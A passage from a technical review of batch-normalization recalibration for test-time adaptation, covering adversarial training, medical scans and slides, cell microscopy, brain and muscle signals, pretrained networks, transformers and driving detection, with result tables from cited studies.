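Researchers have also used separate normalization for adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Adversarial training includes such images in the training data to make the network more robust. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that robustness stayed weak when clean and adversarial images shared normalization layers. It proposed that the two kinds of images come from different domains and should have separate layers.

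*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this by comparing a ResNet-26 trained only on clean images with one trained only on adversarial images. The two networks' normalization means and variances differed clearly. But their weights also differed, so the images may not be the only cause.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found a similar flaw in the earlier evidence, which had compared statistics computed with different affine parameters. When they used the same parameters for clean and adversarial images, the statistics were much closer. The remaining gap was about the same as the gap between clean images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation.

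They then separated the statistics and the affine parameters independently in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Under attack" means accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, here allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Normalization in training | Version used at test time | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | – | 88.1 | 7.0 |
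| Everything separate | Adversarial | 82.8 | 46.2 |
| Everything separate | Clean | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| Only affine parameters separate | Adversarial | 81.9 | 44.6 |
| Only affine parameters separate | Clean | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| Only statistics separate | Adversarial | 85.5 | 43.0 |
| Only statistics separate | Clean | 89.2 | 43.0 |

For these small attacks, separating either the statistics or the affine parameters provided most of the robustness. For attacks twice as large, the affine parameters mattered more. Separating them alone gave 23.4% accuracy under attack, about the same as separating everything (23.1%), while separating only the statistics gave 10.6%. In another experiment, the researchers normalized adversarial images with the statistics of clean images and vice versa, which hardly changed robustness.

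These results weaken the explanation that each kind of image needs its own means and variances. They don't necessarily apply to domains such as computer-generated images and photographs, whose statistics may differ much more. But they show that a benefit from separate normalization layers is not by itself evidence that the statistics caused it.

Choosing the right normalization layers is especially hard here because attackers do not mark the images they have altered. When the affine parameters were separate, the clean layers left almost no robustness, while the adversarial layers lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points. When only the statistics were separate, the clean layers performed well on both kinds of image, but their accuracy was 0% under the larger attacks.

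*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples as extra training data. These examples have their own normalization layers, which the network no longer needs after training. Because the goal is better accuracy on ordinary images, every test image passes through the layers for clean images, and nobody has to identify its domain.

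AdvProp improved a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized ImageNet. Recalibration, by contrast, had almost no effect on ImageNet-A. But AdvProp changes the learned weights and requires far more computation than recalibration. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aimed to reduce this computation, much of which is spent generating the adversarial examples.

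### Training a network to expect batch statistics

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) trains a network for domains absent from its training data. Its simplest version, ARM-BN, makes two changes to ordinary batch normalization. Each training batch comes from a single group, such as the photographs from one camera, and at test time the network recomputes the statistics instead of using saved averages.

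Large random batches drawn from many cameras all have similar statistics, so the weights are never trained on data normalized with a single camera's statistics. If each batch comes from one camera, the statistics differ from batch to batch, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to classify images after the layer has removed that camera's scale and offset. Recomputing the statistics for a new camera removes its scale and offset in the same way. In the paper's image-classification experiments, recomputing the statistics tended to help even without this kind of training, and adding it improved the results further.

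ARM-BN needs a group label for every training image, but it doesn't need separate layers for each group or any target images during training. At test time, the user has to supply a batch of images from the same group but doesn't have to know which group. As with MAML, a single image is not enough for reliable statistics, and the weights were never trained with fixed averages.

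## Does it help across scanners, stains and hospitals?

Recalibration often helps when a network moves to a new hospital, scanner or recording session. In one study, it raised a tumor classifier's balanced accuracy at four new hospitals from little better than guessing to about 86%. But training on images with varied colors achieved nearly as much, and badly composed batches eliminated the gain. Hospitals also differ in their patients, and recalibration can't separate a change in patients from a change in equipment.

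### Why hospitals look like a good case

A scanner images every patient with the same hardware and settings, and a laboratory stains all its slides with the same chemicals. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), even slightly changing one machine's settings can alter brightness and contrast. Such differences affect all of a site's images in a similar way, so they are close to a systematic shift.

However, *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also lists patient populations and changes over time among the causes of shift. Disease rates and tumor sizes can vary between populations, as Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) point out in *Memory Consistent Unsupervised Off-the-Shelf Model Adaptation for Source-Relaxed Medical Image Segmentation*. This variation is a form of label shift, which recalibration handles badly.

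A change of scanner and a change in the share of tumor images can cancel out in the mean. Suppose a channel averages 0 on healthy tissue and 4 on tumor, with variance 1 within each. Half of the training images show tumor, so the source mean is 2. At a new hospital only a tenth do, which would lower the mean to 0.4, but the scanner there also adds 1.6 to every activation. The mean is 2 again, so recalibration does not remove the scanner's offset. The variance has fallen from 5 to 2.44 because fewer images show tumor, so recalibration stretches all the activations by a factor of about 1.4.

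### Tissue slides from five centers

*FUSION* (Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal, 2022) tested recalibration on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five medical centers. They trained a classifier on small patches from one center and tested it on the other four, using 9,690 to 30,517 patches from each.

Their method, FUSION, makes two passes over the target images. The first collects target statistics as a running average. The second standardizes each activation with both sets of statistics and blends the results, with weight w on the target version:

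y = γ · [w · (x − μ_t) / σ_t + (1 − w) · (x − μ_s) / σ_s] + β

Blending standardized activations differs slightly from averaging the statistics. In the earlier one-channel example, with w = 0.8, the blended values have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.9. Averaging the means and variances with the same weight gives mean 0.63 and standard deviation 0.79, both further from the ideal 0 and 1.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing between two classes scores 50%. Each figure is a mean over the four new centers. Color augmentation randomly changes hue, saturation and brightness during training.

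| Method | Without color augmentation (%) | With color augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 53.4 | 84.0 |
| Macenko color matching | 50.1 | 85.8 |
| Vahadane color matching | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| Current batch, classes not balanced | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Current batch, representative of the test set | 85.8 | 91.0 |
| Rule with N = 20 | 68.4 | 90.4 |
| Target statistics from all batches | 85.9 | 91.5 |
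| FUSION | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Color augmentation alone raised accuracy by 30.6 points, nearly as much as the 32.5 points from full recalibration. Augmentation requires no images from the new hospital, so the 7.5 points that recalibration added on top of it are a fairer estimate of recalibration's benefit. That is still a useful improvement, and larger than either color-matching method achieved by making a slide's colors resemble those of a reference slide.

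In the fourth row, recalibration reduced a network's accuracy from 84.0% to almost chance level when batches did not represent the mix of classes in the test set. Such batches arise easily in pathology, because neighboring patches on a slide often show the same kind of tissue. Collecting statistics over all batches first, as FUSION does, avoided the problem.

Blending in the source statistics improved on full recalibration by only 0.7 and 1.7 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the blending weight by grid search, which requires labels, so a hospital without labeled images might gain less. The rule with N did much worse without color augmentation, though with batches of 64 it would give the target statistics 76% of the weight, which is within the range covered by the grid search for FUSION. The weight is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the composition of the batches may matter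 more.

Results were less consistent for segmentation, which used larger images. When the model was trained on another center's data, FUSION raised the Dice score, a measure of overlap, by 5.7 to 8.6 points at three centers. At the fourth, it lowered the score from 50.5% to 48.1%, and full recalibration lowered it to 41.0%. The unadapted scores had standard deviations of 8 to 14 points, so the gains are uncertain. On TUPAC, a tumor dataset from three centers, FUSION matched or beat full recalibration, but every form of recalibration reduced accuracy for one pair of centers.

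### Correcting the slide instead of the network

Bug, Schneider and colleagues had earlier used similar arithmetic to correct the images themselves in *Context-based Normalization of Histological Stains using Deep Convolutional Features* (2017). They cut consecutive slices from five blocks of lung cancer tissue and prepared them using nine protocols, doubling or halving the amount of stain or the thickness of the slice. Neighboring slices contain nearly the same tissue, so differences in color come almost entirely from the preparation.

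Their network standardizes color features by their mean and variance, as batch normalization does. It then applies a different scale and offset at each pixel, based on what a pretrained image classifier detects there. A cell nucleus can therefore receive a different correction from the material around it, whereas recalibration applies one correction to the whole channel.

The corrected images matched the target colors better than those from four older methods, but they had faint tile patterns. Bug and colleagues did not test whether the correction made a diagnostic classifier more accurate. They note that two of the older methods depend on the slide and the reference containing similar mixtures of tissue. Recalibration has the same weakness, so matching colors first would not necessarily avoid it.

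### Faults in magnetic resonance scans

In *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*, Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023) studied faulty scans rather than scans from new hospitals. They trained classifiers on clean knee images to detect damage to the anterior cruciate ligament, the meniscus or the cartilage, then simulated five faults in the test images: wave-like stripes from electrical spikes, noise, uneven brightness, ghost copies of the knee, and patient movement.

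AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the damage than to one without it. AdaBN improved AUROC under stripes and noise, but was less effective against the other faults and could do harm when a fault was severe. Stripes and noise were also the faults that most changed the variances of the first normalization layer.

Layer normalization and group normalization, which compute statistics within a single image, scored 10 to 15 points higher than batch normalization under strong stripes or noise, about 8 points higher under uneven brightness and 4 under ghosting. All three performed about equally well under movement.

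The physics of the faults may partly explain this pattern. Uneven brightness affects some parts of an image more than others, so one mean and variance per channel cannot undo it. MRI noise brightens dark pixels more than bright ones, because the scanner measures two noisy components and takes their combined magnitude, which can't be negative. Noise with standard deviation σ raises a black pixel by 1.25σ on average, but a pixel with brightness 5σ by only about 0.1σ. Recalibration can correct only the average of these changes.

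### Separate layers for each scanner

Another approach is to train one network with separate normalization layers for each scanner, as DSBN does for each domain. In *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols*, Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on three sets of scans to outline seven brain structures. They then added two new sets with four labeled images each. In each set, they used two images to adjust the network and two to decide when to stop.

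| Average Dice score on the new scans (%) | Caltech scans | IXI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared layers, no adaptation | 38.0 | 24.4 |
| Layers of the most similar known scanner | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Those layers adjusted with four labeled images | 84.1 | 71.5 |
| Whole shared network adjusted with four labeled images | 85.2 | 78.5 |
| Network trained only for this scanner, with 20 labeled images | 89.3 | 81.0 |

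Adjusting the whole network gave slightly better results on the new scans but much worse results on some of the old ones. After adjustment to the IXI scans, the network's score on the first known set fell from 85.3% to 7.5%. With separate layers for each scanner, scores on the old scanners stayed exactly the same, because neither their layers nor the shared weights changed.

This shows that changing a few numbers per channel can adapt a network to a new scanner, but it doesn't show that recalibration can do so. Karani and colleagues used labels to adjust the affine parameters and did not report results from recomputing only the means and variances. The labels came from a software package, not from human experts.

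When they ran the Caltech scans through the layers for a different type of MRI image, the Dice score was 3.2%. A system with separate layers therefore needs an accurate record of which scanner and protocol produced each image, and an error in that record could make the output useless.

Earlier attempts to pool prostate scans from different hospitals had brought little benefit or lowered accuracy. *MS-Net* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2020) used separate batch-normalization layers for scans from hospitals in Nijmegen, Boston and Dijon, and improved segmentation at all three. These layers are only part of its design, however. MS-Net also trains an extra branch for each hospital and transfers what the branches learn to the shared network.

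To justify separate batch-normalization layers for each hospital, Liu and colleagues trained one network per hospital and showed that the saved means and variances differed, especially in the middle layers. Some of that difference could come from the networks' weights, which started the same but diverged during training. Differences in the images might not be due to the scanners either, because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in whether they used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed close to the prostate.

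Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling images. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own images and shares only network weights, which a central server averages. FedBN leaves all the normalization layers out of this averaging, so each hospital keeps its own. SiloBN leaves out only the means and variances and shares the affine parameters. A hospital that joins later needs only unlabeled images to compute its statistics with SiloBN, while FedBN gives it no affine parameters of its own.

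### Adapting to a single scan

A clinic often needs a result for one patient without waiting for more scans. Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, studied this case for gray matter in spinal cord MRI (four sites), lungs in chest X-rays (three) and blood vessels in retinal photographs (three). They trained a network on each site and tested it on the other sites with the same type of image, which gives 24 pairs of training and test sites.

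| Weight on the source statistics | Average Dice score (%) | Trained on spinal cord site 2 | Trained on spinal cord site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.0 | 72.9 | 34.0 |
| 80% | 68.6 | 72.4 | 37.7 |
| 60% | 70.5 | 71.1 | 41.6 |
| 40% | 71.2 | 69.7 | 45.8 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| 0% | 68.8 | 65.8 | 47.3 |
| InTEnt | 71.7 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Even normalizing with the statistics of a single target image alone scored 4.8 points higher on average than normalizing with the source statistics. In image classification, the same procedure had reduced accuracy to chance. Segmentation is different because one image contains many pixels of every class, including the background, so the image's statistics depend less on which patient it shows.

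The best weight varies by site. The network trained on site 2 did best with its source statistics unchanged, while the one trained on site 3 needed mostly target statistics. InTEnt therefore makes six predictions, one for each weight in the table, and averages them, giving more influence to those with low entropy (high confidence). It computes entropy separately for the predicted object and the background so that a large, easy background doesn't dominate.

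The confidence weighting adds little. After Dong and colleagues rescale the entropies, the most confident prediction can count at most 2.7 times as much as the least confident. A plain average of the six predictions scored 71.4%, and a fixed source weight of 40% scored 71.2%. Using only the most confident prediction was worse, at 69.4%, because a network can be confidently wrong. Averaging is useful mainly because it avoids having to pick a weight without labels, though at some sites it does worse than the best weight.

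More recent work tends to combine normalization statistics with other adjustments. In *Breaking the Single-Stage Barrier*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) alter the coarse patterns in each image to bring its statistics inside the network closer to the source statistics, the reverse of recalibration. They then adjust the affine parameters, using the network's own predictions in place of labels. On retinal photographs from five institutions, which arrived one at a time, the average Dice score was 1.23 points higher than with the best previous method. Because that method also adapts the network, the difference doesn't show how much adaptation improves on an unadapted network.

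### Cells photographed in 51 experiments

In cell biology, the same experiment can produce visibly different images from one week to the next. Biologists call these differences batch effects. Here, a batch is a round of laboratory work, not a group of images that a network processes together.

In *RxRx1*, Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) released 125,510 microscope images from 51 experimental batches. The task is to identify which of 1,108 genetic treatments (or 31 control conditions) a group of cells received. They trained on 33 experimental batches and tested on the other 18. In their version of AdaBN, each training minibatch came from a single experimental batch, and at test time the network used the statistics of each new experimental batch.

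AdaBN raised accuracy on new experiments from 75.1% to 87.1%. Networks trained on images from all 51 experiments reached 91.1% on other images from the same experiments, so AdaBN closed three quarters of the accuracy gap between familiar and new experiments. It helped most where training data were scarce. For a type of bone cancer cell with only three experiments in the training set, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 68.2%.

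Sypetkowski and colleagues also tried gradient reversal, which trains a network to produce features that can't be used to identify the experiment. This worked on familiar experiments, but accuracy on the main task fell to 71.2% on new ones. With AdaBN, a classifier could still identify the experiment from the features 16.4% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. So removing all traces of the laboratory conditions was neither necessary nor sufficient for good results.

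The 12-point gain comes from both using new statistics at test time and training with statistics from one experiment at a time. Sypetkowski and colleagues did not recalibrate the ordinary network, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. Research on adaptive risk minimization, which trains networks in much the same way, suggests that both help.

They also varied how they standardized the pixels before the images entered the network:

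| Pixel means and deviations computed over | Ordinary network (%) | AdaBN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 60.8 | 78.4 |
| All images of the experiment | 68.6 | 83.7 |
| All images of the plate | 73.4 | 82.6 |
| The image itself | 75.1 | 87.1 |

Standardizing each image separately raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 14.3 points, more than AdaBN added afterwards. Simple preprocessing is therefore worth trying first. But AdaBN still helped after every kind of preprocessing, so the experiments must also differ in ways that a single pixel adjustment does not correct.

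RxRx1 is also an unusually favorable test. Every experiment repeats the same set of treatments, so the class mix hardly changes and a change in the mean mostly reflects laboratory conditions. Hospitals can't control the mix of diseases among their patients in this way.

### Brain and muscle signals

In recordings of brain or muscle activity, changing the person or session is like changing the scanner. Electrodes sit in slightly different places each time, and their contact with the skin varies.

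*Calibration-free online test-time adaptation for electroencephalography motor imagery decoding* (Wimpff, Döbler and Yang, 2023) tested networks that use electrical signals from the scalp to detect which movement a person is imagining. It used two datasets of nine people each and computed target statistics from the latest 32 trials.

| Accuracy (%) | Source statistics | Target statistics | Equal mix |
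|---|---|---|---|
| New person, four movements | 57.4 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| New person, two movements | 78.8 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Same person, new session, four movements | 76.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Same person, new session, two movements | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

Recalibration helped more with a new person than with a new session, as expected given the larger shift. Mixing made little difference with 32 trials but was important with fewer. Wimpff and colleagues also corrected the correlations between electrodes before the signals entered the network. Adding this correction to recalibration gained about one more point with four movements and 0.3 points with two, so correlations account for some of the remaining shift.

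*Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied muscle signals from the forearm, which can control a prosthetic hand. Ten people performed seven grasps in ten sessions over five days. For each person, the network was trained on the first five sessions and tested on the last five.

Relying heavily on target statistics could reduce accuracy when only two or four unlabeled grasps from the new session were available, but recalibrating with 21 grasps raised accuracy by about 12 points. Two grasps can cover at most two of the seven classes, so the early statistics reflect particular movements as much as the new session. Touko and colleagues therefore increase the weight on target statistics in proportion to the amount of data received. If the weight grew too fast, the error rate fluctuated before settling.

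When the network adapted to a tenth of a grasp and kept the new statistics, its accuracy on other sessions fell by 9 points. A more elaborate method, which changes some weights to match the full distribution of features, gained about 13 points with either a tenth of a grasp or 21 grasps. Without stored training examples, it also lowered accuracy on other sessions. So a device that a person puts on every morning should start from the source statistics each time.

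### What a hospital would need to check

All of these studies used stored images or recordings. None measured how recalibration affects diagnoses or patients in a working hospital, so a hospital would have to collect that evidence itself before changing a network's statistics.

The sample used to estimate the statistics should include many patients, because images of one patient resemble each other. Suppose two slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2 in some channel, and slices from different patients are uncorrelated. Then 200 slices from one patient estimate the channel's mean about as precisely as 5 independent slices would, while 10 slices from each of 20 patients estimate it about as precisely as 71 independent slices. The sample should also contain the usual mix of diagnoses and come from one scanner and one protocol.

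A laboratory could make the statistics depend less on its mix of patients by computing them from reference material. In RxRx1, standardizing the pixels with control images alone worked about as well as using all images of an experiment (68.4% against 68.6%). A pathology laboratory might similarly stain slices of the same tissue block with every round of slides. It is not yet known whether images of these slices would also give good statistics for the deeper layers.

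The hospital then needs labeled local cases to test the network, and overall accuracy is a poor measure for that test. If 5% of patients have a disease and recalibration lowers the share of them that the network detects from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point, or not at all if false alarms fall slightly. The hospital should count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately for each scanner and major patient group.

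This is slow when the disease is rare. At a disease rate of 5%, only 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If the network detects 90% of them, the margin of error on that estimate is about 8 percentage points in either direction. Running both versions of the network on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, and experts can concentrate on the cases where they disagree. During this trial, doctors should see only the results of the version already in use.

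If the new version does better, the hospital can freeze the new version's statistics, record which images they came from, and keep the old version available. It would need to check again when it has a new scanner, protocol, stain supplier or group of patients. A network whose statistics update with every patient is much harder to approve, because the network in use is no longer quite the one that passed the test.

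## Does it still matter for networks with large-scale pretraining or no batch normalization?

Recalibration made no difference on ImageNet-C for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion images, and it made a larger one worse. Networks without batch normalization, including most vision transformers, have no saved statistics to replace. But batch-normalized networks are still in use, and many newer adaptation methods begin by recomputing the statistics, which accounts for a large part of their gains on corrupted images.

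### Networks pretrained on billions of images

Schneider and colleagues tested three versions of ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet-50. One was trained only on ImageNet. The other two were trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images with weak labels, mainly hashtags, and then on ImageNet.

| Network | Pretraining | mCE with source statistics | mCE with target statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | None | 66.6 | 56.7 |
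| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture. Pretraining lowered the mCE by 14.9 points, more than the 9.9 points from recalibration, and recalibrating the pretrained network gave almost no further improvement.

Nado and colleagues found a similar failure in an EfficientNet, another convolutional network, trained with Noisy Student. This technique trains a network on ImageNet and on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, using labels that an earlier network predicted. On ImageNet-C, the EfficientNet had worse accuracy and confidence calibration with prediction-time statistics than with its source statistics.

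### Had the networks already seen the corruptions?

Nado and colleagues suggest that JFT contains many images resembling those in ImageNet-C, and that the source statistics reflect those images. Statistics from a small batch would then be a poor replacement. Schneider and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining removes the shift, so clean and corrupted images produce activations with similar means and variances.

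The explanation from Schneider and colleagues fits the Instagram networks better. Their last stage of training used ImageNet, and running averages reflect only the last few dozen batches. Unless the developers froze the statistics, the saved values describe ImageNet images, so the benefit of pretraining must come from the weights. If a filter responds to a blurred edge much as it does to a sharp one, its mean and variance hardly change, and recalibration has little to correct. Recalibration can still lower accuracy. For example, the mismatch between cropped training images and test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by half a point. A similar effect may explain part of the larger network's loss.

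*LAION-C* (2025) supports the idea that large training sets already contain the corruptions. It notes that web images include blur and JPEG artifacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on them. It introduces six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these networks. Recalibrating the Instagram networks on these distortions would test whether pretraining helps only with familiar ones. If so, recalibration should work again, and it might also remain useful for shifts caused by a laboratory's stain or a satellite's sensor, which are rare in web photographs.

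Heavily pretrained networks can still benefit from training on their own predictions for unlabeled target images. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) did this in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, changing only the affine parameters γ and β in most experiments. They report consistent improvements regardless of architecture or pretraining, and an mCE of 22.0 with EfficientNet-L2, a very large Noisy Student network.

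This is informative because changing γ and β can do everything that recalibration does. Leaving out ε, a layer that keeps its source statistics gives exactly the recalibrated output if its affine parameters become

γ′ = γ · σ_s / σ_t

β′ = β + γ · (μ_s − μ_t) / σ_t

In the earlier one-channel example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the new scale is 2 and the new offset is −4. An activation of 4.5 then becomes 2 · (4.5 − 2) − 4 = 1, the same value as with target statistics. The results of Rusak and colleagues therefore suggest that better scales and offsets exist even for heavily pretrained networks, but that matching means and variances does not find them.

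### Networks with no saved statistics

Layer normalization, which most vision transformers use, and group normalization both compute the mean and variance from a single input. Neither keeps averages from training, so both work the same way in training and testing.

Group normalization can still pass a shift on to later layers. Suppose a group contains two channels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a corruption adds 2 to the first channel only. The group's mean is now 1 and its variance is 2 (1 within each channel plus 1 from the difference between their means). After normalization, the channels have means of 0.71 and −0.71, although the later weights were trained on channels with mean 0. Batch normalization with target statistics would return both means to 0.

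Schneider and colleagues compared networks of three depths on ImageNet-C:

| mCE | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, source statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Group normalization | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Batch normalization, target statistics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

They conclude that batch normalization does not cause networks' vulnerability to corruptions. Networks without it also experience an internal shift, but their parameters absorb the shift, making it harder to correct. The recalibrated ResNet-50 did better than even the 152-layer network with group normalization. However, only the recalibrated networks could use other images with the same corruption. Group normalization did better on ObjectNet, where images share no such change.

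In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues retuned a ResNet-20 for each type of normalization. Prediction-time batch normalization improved both accuracy and confidence calibration. Instance normalization, which standardizes each channel of each image separately, improved confidence calibration but lowered accuracy. It probably removes useful differences between images, as recomputing batch-normalization statistics on a single image does.

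Training can matter more than the type of normalization. Mehrbod and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks with publicly available weights on ImageNet-C at medium severity. The network with group normalization had 55.7% accuracy without adaptation, while the one with batch normalization had 53.1% even after recalibration. The group-normalized network was also 5.5 points more accurate on images with altered color saturation, which barely affects either network, so it was probably a stronger classifier to begin with.

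### Matching percentiles in transformers

The percentile matching of Mehrbod and colleagues, called Adaptive Quantile Recalibration (AQR), works with any type of normalization because it corrects the output of the normalization layer and not its statistics. It uses 101 percentiles per channel, from the 0th to the 100th. If an activation x lies between the current batch's percentiles t₁ and t₂, and the matching source percentiles are s₁ and s₂, then

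corrected x = s₁ + (x − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁) · (s₂ − s₁)

Suppose the 60th and 61st percentiles are 4.0 and 4.2 in the batch but 2.0 and 2.1 in the source data. An activation of 4.1 lies halfway between the batch values, so it becomes 2.05. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this mapping requires someone with access to the training images to record the source percentiles.

The lowest and highest values need special treatment because a large sample nearly always contains more extreme values than a small one. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore estimate the source extremes by averaging the smallest and largest values over 1,000 draws of 100 values each. On ImageNet-C with batches of 128, this raised a batch-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%. Clipping the extreme values instead affected only about 2% of activations but left an accuracy of 3.4%, so the network evidently depends heavily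 on its strongest responses.

AQR also needs finely spaced percentiles. With 11 percentiles instead of 101, accuracy at medium severity fell from 53.9% to 46.4%, well below the 53.1% from matching only means and variances. The drop was smaller with larger batches.

In vision transformers on ImageNet, AQR worked better when applied only to the top half of the network than when applied to all of it. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a signal that runs through the whole network. Normalization happens at the start of a block and does not change the stream. Mehrbod and colleagues suggest that correcting the normalized values therefore leaves the corruption in the stream, which carries it to later blocks.

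| Accuracy at medium severity on ImageNet-C (%) | No adaptation | Means and variances of the batch | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 41.6 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 55.7 | – | 58.1 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7 | – | 52.7 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 60.0 | – | 63.8 |

AQR improved both transformers on all 19 corruptions. With group normalization, accuracy rose on average, and by 15.7 points on glass blur, but it fell on 10 corruptions, including every type of noise. Correcting channel distributions after training is therefore possible without batch normalization, but the average gains are much smaller than the 12.8 points in the batch-normalized network.

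The pretrained transformer gained slightly more than the one trained only on ImageNet, so pretraining does not always remove the benefit of correcting distributions. But it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, far fewer than the Instagram collection. Which transformer gained more also depended on the corruption. AQR added 1.2 points to the pretrained network and 4.5 to the other for Gaussian noise, but 11.0 and 4.8 for glass blur.

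AQR also outperformed TENT and SAR, which both update weights, but those methods had little chance to adapt in this test. Mehrbod and colleagues allowed only one update per batch and reset the weights after each batch, which suits rapidly changing data but prevents gradual learning.

Maharana and colleagues note that layer normalization makes transformers incompatible with methods that rely on batch statistics. They describe alternatives such as FOA, which learns extra network inputs called prompts. FOA needs only forward passes and leaves the original weights unchanged.

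### Detecting objects from a moving car

Researchers were still adapting batch-normalization statistics in 2026. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, propose a layer called LearnableBN that learns how much to rely on the current images. The paper reports a maximum improvement of about 10% on nuScenes-C, a set of driving scenes with simulated bad weather and camera faults.

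An earlier version, *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024), shows why self-driving is a difficult case. It tested BEVFormer, a detector that combines several camera views into one map of the car's surroundings, giving it one scene at a time. The scores below combine how many objects the detector found with how accurately it estimated properties such as their position, size and speed. Higher is better.

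| Average detection score | Low light | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 0.321 | 0.480 | 0.333 |
| AdaBN | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| ReviseBN, which mixes in target statistics | 0.263 | 0.418 | 0.356 |
| LearnableBN | 0.347 | 0.481 | 0.379 |

The result labeled AdaBN probably reflects poor estimates from single scenes, because the score collapsed even in fog, which had done relatively little harm. AdaBN normally pools many images, so this is not a fair test of it.

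LearnableBN gives each layer its own weight φ for the current scene's statistics, starting at 0.00001:

saved μ ← (1 − φ) · saved μ + φ · current μ

The variance follows the same rule. If φ stayed at its starting value, the source statistics would still have about 94% of the weight after 6,000 scenes. The method adjusts φ by gradient descent to make predictions more confident, with an extra term that discourages overconfidence. It then adapts in two stages, with a higher learning rate in the second, and skips the scenes where the networks from the two stages disagree most.

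With the ordinary confidence objective and no correction of the saved statistics after each update, the learned weight lowered the motion-blur score from 0.333 to 0.329. The new objective and the correction together raised the score to 0.371, and the two-stage procedure raised it to 0.379. On images with altered brightness, even the full method scored slightly below the source statistics (0.484 against 0.491).

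Ordinary recalibration can work for driving scenes too. On KITTI-C, another set of corrupted driving images, it raised a single-camera detector's average precision for pedestrians from 4.1 to 8.5, averaged over 12 corruptions. LearnableBN reached 11.3, so recalibration alone achieved more than half of LearnableBN's improvement. All three scores are low, so the detector still missed or misplaced most pedestrians.

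### The first step of larger methods

TENT and many of its successors normalize with target statistics before they update any weights. Maharana and colleagues call adjusting these statistics the "cornerstone" of efficient test-time adaptation. Restoring the source statistics in part of such a method shows how much the method can depend on target statistics.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied methods in which a student network learns from a teacher's predictions on the target images. The teacher's weights are usually a slowly changing average of the student's past weights, so the student's mistakes eventually affect the teacher and return to the student as training labels. The researchers prevented this by freezing the teacher's weights, but let its normalization statistics keep adapting. They then repeated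 the experiment with source statistics in the teacher. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with adapted teacher statistics, then the accuracy with source statistics. Each test sequence ran 20 times in a row.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet126 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 85.4 → 83.2 | 40.4 → 24.8 | 38.1 → 35.3 | 64.4 → 63.3 | −5.4 |
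| CoTTA | 68.3 → 49.4 | 35.4 → 17.6 | 39.6 → 35.5 | 56.0 → 52.3 | −11.1 |
| RoTTA | 79.7 → 61.1 | 32.9 → 16.2 | 39.7 → 37.4 | 56.6 → 51.8 | −10.6 |

With source statistics in the teacher, CoTTA averaged 38.7% and RoTTA 41.6%, compared with 41.4% for a network without adaptation, so neither method brought a meaningful benefit. The losses reached 18.9 points on the corruption benchmarks but never exceeded 4.8 points on the natural shifts, where recalibration also helps less when used alone. The experiment probably understates the value of target statistics, because the student, which makes the final predictions, still used them.

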